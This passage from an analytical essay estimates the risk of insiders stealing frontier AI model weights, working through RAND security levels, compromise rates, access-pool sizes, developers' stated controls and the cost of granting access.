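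RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The limits are hard to meet when serving customers. Ten billion words of English text take up about 60 GB, so an installation that returned that much each day would use up a yearly limit of 5% of a terabyte in less than a day. By a rough calculation, the company would need more than 400 installations to stay within the limit, each with its own copy of the weights to protect. The limits are much easier to meet for internal research with small outputs.

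### Monitoring and testing

Monitoring lowers s only if somebody acts before the weights leave, because the company can't recall a stolen copy. An alert the next morning may help convict the thief, but it doesn't reduce the chance of theft except by deterring others. At the third level, RAND recommends automated detection of unusual activity and manual review of a sample of interactions with the weights.

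Colleagues can also help by noticing warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data out, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That figure doesn't measure the chance that colleagues would stop a theft, because people may not report what they notice and the cases include only employees who were caught.

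RAND also wants companies to maintain several independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It asks for two layers at the third level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. If an insider had a 20% chance of getting past each layer, two layers would reduce s to 4% and four to 0.16%. But the chances can be multiplied this way only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off two of the layers, they count as one for that person.

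A company can estimate s directly by paying specialists to attempt a theft. RAND recommends that an outside team receive employee credentials, the system's design and substantial funding. If the team failed in all of 20 independent attempts, the company could say with 95% confidence that s was below about 14%. For the pool of 240, that would put the five-year chance of theft below 1.7%, if the estimate of r is right and the team is as capable as a real insider. The company would learn much less from 20 attempts against the same weakness.

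### What the developers say they have in place

Anthropic gave the most detailed account in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections, which it said included more than 100 new security controls. Access to weights is temporary and requires a second approval, a form of two-person authorisation. Anthropic also described "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It expected these limits eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, but did not say that they already were. It called the limits a step towards isolated networks, should those become necessary, and said it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

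Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists monitoring of proposed code changes and automated monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the industry recommendations in the company's rewritten safety policy include RAND's fourth security level, which is well beyond what Anthropic says it has achieved against insiders.

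OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists access controls, hardened infrastructure, controls on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme. Such a list is weak evidence about s without the size of the data limits or the results of tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it and the company's older Preparedness Framework together describe OpenAI's practices, so an outside analyst needs to read both.

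In April 2026, Google raised the security level it recommends for models with dangerous capabilities. The new "Security Level 2+" consists of RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This partly fills a gap, since RAND's second level does not cover insiders.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to accept a security level below the recommended one if it judges the lower level adequate, for example because it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. If every developer's controls were weak, matching them would be weak evidence about s. Google DeepMind says it uses penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, on its security infrastructure. It also says it cannot always anticipate which protections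 models beyond the current frontier will need, and may choose them only when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

Anthropic states most clearly which threats it cannot yet stop. Roughly the whole access pool, including anyone in it who works for a state, falls outside the threats its ASL-3 standard aims to stop. Anthropic therefore does not claim a low s for these people, though not all of them would necessarily succeed.

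Excluding state-backed insiders could matter most, because an intelligence service can supply skills and equipment that an employee acting alone would lack. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to test their defences against insiders with such help. Suppose a quarter of the compromised people in the pool of 240 worked for a state and had a 50% chance of success, while the others had a 5% chance. The five-year chance of theft would be 1.9%, and the state-backed quarter would account for 77% of the expected thefts. Halving the 5% chance for the others would lower the total only to 1.7%.

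## Working an estimate through and deciding how many people get access

A hypothetical AI company must decide how many people can access the weights of its best model over the next three years. It could limit access to the 40 people who run the storage and make copies, add researchers and infrastructure engineers for a total of 400, or include nearly all of its technical staff, about 4,000 people. In 2024 Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access even at the companies he thought took security most seriously, so 400 is probably the most realistic of the three.

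### From headcount to a chance of theft

If each figure is the whole access pool and the pool stays the same size, the three pools accumulate 120, 1,200 and 12,000 person-years. The formula 1 − exp(−m) gives the chance of at least one compromised person.

| Yearly rate per person (r) | 40 people | 400 people | 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% | 11% | 70% |
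| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 70% | nearly 100% |

One in a million is close to the rate of known espionage among Americans with security clearances. One in 1,000 is slightly above the estimate for Los Alamos. The company uses 1 in 10,000, which is at the top of the range for state espionage and near the rate that the few accusations at AI companies suggest.

The next step is to correct for targeting. Suppose a foreign intelligence service accounts for a quarter of the expected compromises in the pool of 400, can see who has access, and would make the same effort against a pool of any size. Of the expected 0.12 compromised people, 0.03 is then fixed and 0.09 is proportional to headcount. The expected number of compromised people is 0.009 + 0.03 = 0.039 in the pool of 40 and 0.9 + 0.03 = 0.93 in the pool of 4,000.

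The last step is to correct for security controls by multiplying m by s, the chance of success, which the company puts at one in ten.

| At r = 1 in 10,000 | 40 people | 400 people | 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a compromised insider | 1.2% | 11% | 70% |
| The same, corrected for targeting | 3.8% | 11% | 61% |
| Chance of theft if s is 10% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 8.9% |

Cutting the pool from 4,000 to 400 divides the chance of theft by more than seven. Cutting it again to 40 divides it by only three, because most of the remaining risk comes from a recruiter, and that risk doesn't depend on how many people have access. To lower that risk, the company would have to hide who has access, help staff report recruitment attempts, or strengthen its controls.

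### Which input matters most

The company can test the result for the pool of 400 by changing one input at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Chance of theft over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate (r) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.12% to 11% |
| Chance of success (s) | 1% to 50% | 0.12% to 5.8% |
| True size of the pool | 200 to 800 | 0.75% to 2.1% |
| Share of risk from a fixed recruiting effort | 0% to 50% | 1.2% throughout |

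The rate affects the estimate most, followed by the chance of success. The share of risk from recruiters doesn't affect the estimate for 400 people because that total is already fixed. The share matters when the company considers giving fewer people access. With 40 people, the chance of theft would be 0.12% if the share were zero and 0.66% if it were half.

The company can do little to narrow its estimate of r, but it can test s by staging thefts. An outsider will find s harder to estimate. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls that protect its weights, but the public version redacts caveats on six of them and doesn't identify which six.

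Setting every input to its worst value gives a 65% chance of theft, and setting every input to its best gives less than 0.01%. Neither is likely, since all the errors would have to be in the same direction. If each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent, the analyst can combine the ranges by taking the logarithm of each range's top-to-bottom ratio, squaring the logarithms, adding the squares and taking the square root. The result is the logarithm of the combined ratio. For the expected number of thefts, the ratios are 100 for r, 50 for s and 2.8 for the size of the pool, which combine to about 460. The chance of theft then ranges from roughly 0.04% to 17%, which is wide but rules out both "negligible" and "almost certain".

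### The price of one more person

A company rarely chooses between 40 people and 400 in a single decision. More often, a manager asks for access for one more engineer. The expected cost of agreeing, per year, is:

r × s × loss

With r at 1 in 10,000, s at 10% and a loss of $10 billion if the weights are stolen, giving the engineer access adds an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If a quarter of the risk comes from a recruiter whose effort is fixed, that quarter does not grow when the engineer joins, so the added loss falls to $75,000 a year.

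The $10 billion is an assumption. Gekker and colleagues put the commercial value of weights in the billions, while Nevo's 2024 figure was at least hundreds of millions of dollars. If the loss were $500 million, the price would be $5,000 a year, which almost any manager would pay.

Uncertainty about r raises the price. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, the average is 3.7 in 10,000 and the price is $370,000. Averaging the rates is right here because the expected loss grows in proportion to the rate, as long as each theft does its own damage. It isn't right for the chance of at least one compromised insider, which levels off as the rate rises. The highest rate makes up most of the average, so an analyst who uses only the middle rate will set the price too low.

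The company should compare the price with the value that access adds to the engineer's work, which is usually much less than the value of the work itself. Suppose the work is worth $1 million a year. If it would be worth 5% less without direct access, access is worth $50,000 and the company should refuse it. If it would be worth 20% less, access is worth $200,000 and the company should grant it.

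The cost also depends on how long each person has access. Giving an engineer access to the weights for a two-month project costs about $17,000 at the original price, if the company then removes the engineer's ability to request access again.

A company can set the size of the pool by repeating this comparison for everyone who wants access. If access is worth more than $100,000 a year for 190 of the 400 people, the pool should have 190 members. Few companies could measure those values precisely, but even a rough ranking would show which permissions people keep out of habit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied the protection of research know-how, also leave it to each organisation to judge whether stronger security is worth the lost productivity.

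### When the public bears the loss

An estimate of the expected loss from giving people access is right only if it counts everyone's losses. A company has commercial reasons to protect its weights, but RAND points out that the risks from future models may also give the wider public a stake in keeping the weights secure.

For example, suppose a theft would cost the company $10 billion, and the thief would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $4 trillion. The expected loss to other people from a theft is $40 billion. Giving one more person access adds $500,000 a year in expected losses, but the company bears only $100,000 of that. It will give access to an engineer whose access is worth $200,000 a year, although the expected harm is more than twice the benefit.

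Even a company that could be sued for the whole disaster would not bear all of the loss, because its owners can lose only what the company is worth. A company could therefore choose too large a pool even if it knew r and s exactly.

The public also gets some of the benefits of access. Nevo included interpretability researchers among those who need the weights, and their work may make models safer for everyone. A company that counts the public's losses should count these gains too. Otherwise, it may cut safety researchers' access first because their work brings in the least revenue.

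A government could respond by making companies liable, setting a maximum acceptable chance of theft, or paying for some of the security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a version of the last option, a national programme to reach the highest of RAND's security levels through work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities. Better vetting would lower r, and better hardware would lower s, so a company could give the same number of people access at less risk to the public.

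Setting a maximum chance of theft may account for the public's losses better than pricing them, since nobody can reliably price a disaster that has never happened. Setting a maximum also makes it easier to see what divided RAND's experts.

### Why experts disagreed about the low tens

Some experts wanted access cut to "the low tens", while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Both groups could be right, given different values of r and s.

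Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of theft over three years should stay below 1%. The largest acceptable pool is then about 0.01 / (3 × r × s), leaving out the correction for targeting:

| Yearly rate (r) | Half would succeed | One in ten would succeed | One in 100 would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 670 | 3,350 | 33,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67 | 335 | 3,350 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 33 | 335 |

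A limit of 30 people is necessary if r × s is about 1 in 9,000. That could mean a compromise rate (r) of 2.2 in 10,000 if half of compromised insiders would succeed (s = 50%), or 1.1 in 1,000 if one in ten would. A pool of 400 is acceptable only if r × s is below about 1 in 120,000. Even the Los Alamos rate is low enough for that if s is 1%, but if s is 50%, r has to be below 1.7 in 100,000.

The experts could have disagreed even if they shared a view of how likely people are to be compromised. RAND also found deep disagreement about how much its higher security levels achieve. One expert thought the third level was enough to stop every kind of attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Someone who takes the first view might set s at 1% and accept 3,350 people at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Someone who takes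 the second might set s near 100% for an insider with a state's help, and accept only 33. RAND doesn't report whether the same people took the same side in both disputes.

Whether a cut is feasible or justified is a separate question. Nevo wanted far fewer people to have access, but he conceded that companies, in some sense, need hundreds of people with access to do their work. A cut can therefore be necessary for security and still impossible without new tools. Whether it is justified depends on the loss that access could lead to and on what the access is worth, and two experts who agree on r and s could still disagree about that loss.

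### How restricted interfaces narrow the gap

The calculation supports RAND's view that better interfaces would ease this trade-off. If 400 people have direct access, 1 in 10,000 is compromised each year, and half of compromised insiders would succeed, the chance of theft over three years is 5.8%. Cutting the pool to 40 lowers it to 0.6%. If the company instead keeps direct access for 20 people and moves the other 380 to a restricted interface, through which only 1 in 100 compromised insiders would succeed, the chance falls to 0.4%, and nobody has to stop working with the model.

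If a compromise would cause a loss of $10 billion, each additional person with direct access adds $500,000 a year in expected losses, while each additional user of the interface adds $10,000. Experts who would limit access to the low tens of people may therefore be right about direct access, and those who would allow hundreds may be right about the interface.

This depends on an interface that people can work with. Nevo suggested that researchers could run any code they like on the weights if only about 100 bits a second came back, which he thought was as much as a person can take in. At that speed, a single thief would need about 2,500 years to extract one terabyte. A chart would be slow to send as an image, but the system could send only the data points and let the researcher's computer draw it. Companies would have to build such tools. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati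 and colleagues, 2026) includes productivity among its aims for data centres at the highest security level.

A flaw in the interface would affect all 380 users at once. If the flaw let half of any compromised users succeed, the chance of theft would return to 5.8%. The interface is therefore safer than cutting access to 40 people only if the chance of such a flaw is below about 3%. Until a company has tested its interface thoroughly, it has no good reason to assume the chance is that low, and the experts who want a smaller pool have the stronger case.

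### Checking someone else's estimate

Published estimates of insider risk often give a single percentage. Five questions help to judge whether it means anything.

1. **Who is in the pool?** The estimate should state what its members could do with their access. Counting the 50,000 or so contractors who could use Anthropic's models, at 1 in 10,000 each, would make a compromised insider almost certain within three years, but being able to use a model is different from being able to copy it.
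2. **Where does the rate come from?** The cases and the person-years should cover the same group of people, and the analyst should explain any allowance for undiscovered cases.
3. **What period does it cover?** For 400 people at 1 in 10,000, the chance of a compromised insider is 4% over one year, 11% over three and 33% over ten. The rate may also change. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes other ways of getting unrestricted use of its models, rud.is reports. If the rate doubled each year, the three-year chance would be 24%.
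4. **Does it allow for dependence?** Recruiters, layoffs and shared flaws can all make the independent formula misleading, especially as a guide to what a smaller pool would achieve.
5. **Is there a range?** An estimate of 1.2% with no range suggests far more knowledge than anyone has. The analyst should also identify the input that contributes most to the uncertainty.

Nevo's example of fifty trusted employees shows how to use the list. He clearly defined the pool as people with full permission to read the weights. He gave each a 2% chance of stealing them because he guessed that a chief executive could be at most 98% confident that an employee wouldn't. That guess isn't based on actual cases. He also assumed the employees' chances were independent and gave no range, though he called the calculation "somewhat simplistic".

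The most important missing detail is the period that the 2% covers. If 2% is the chance over a thirty-year career, the yearly rate is about 7 in 10,000, which is within the range for Los Alamos, and the chance of at least one thief among the fifty people over three years is about 10%. If 2% is the chance in a single year, the chance of at least one thief over the same three years is 95%.
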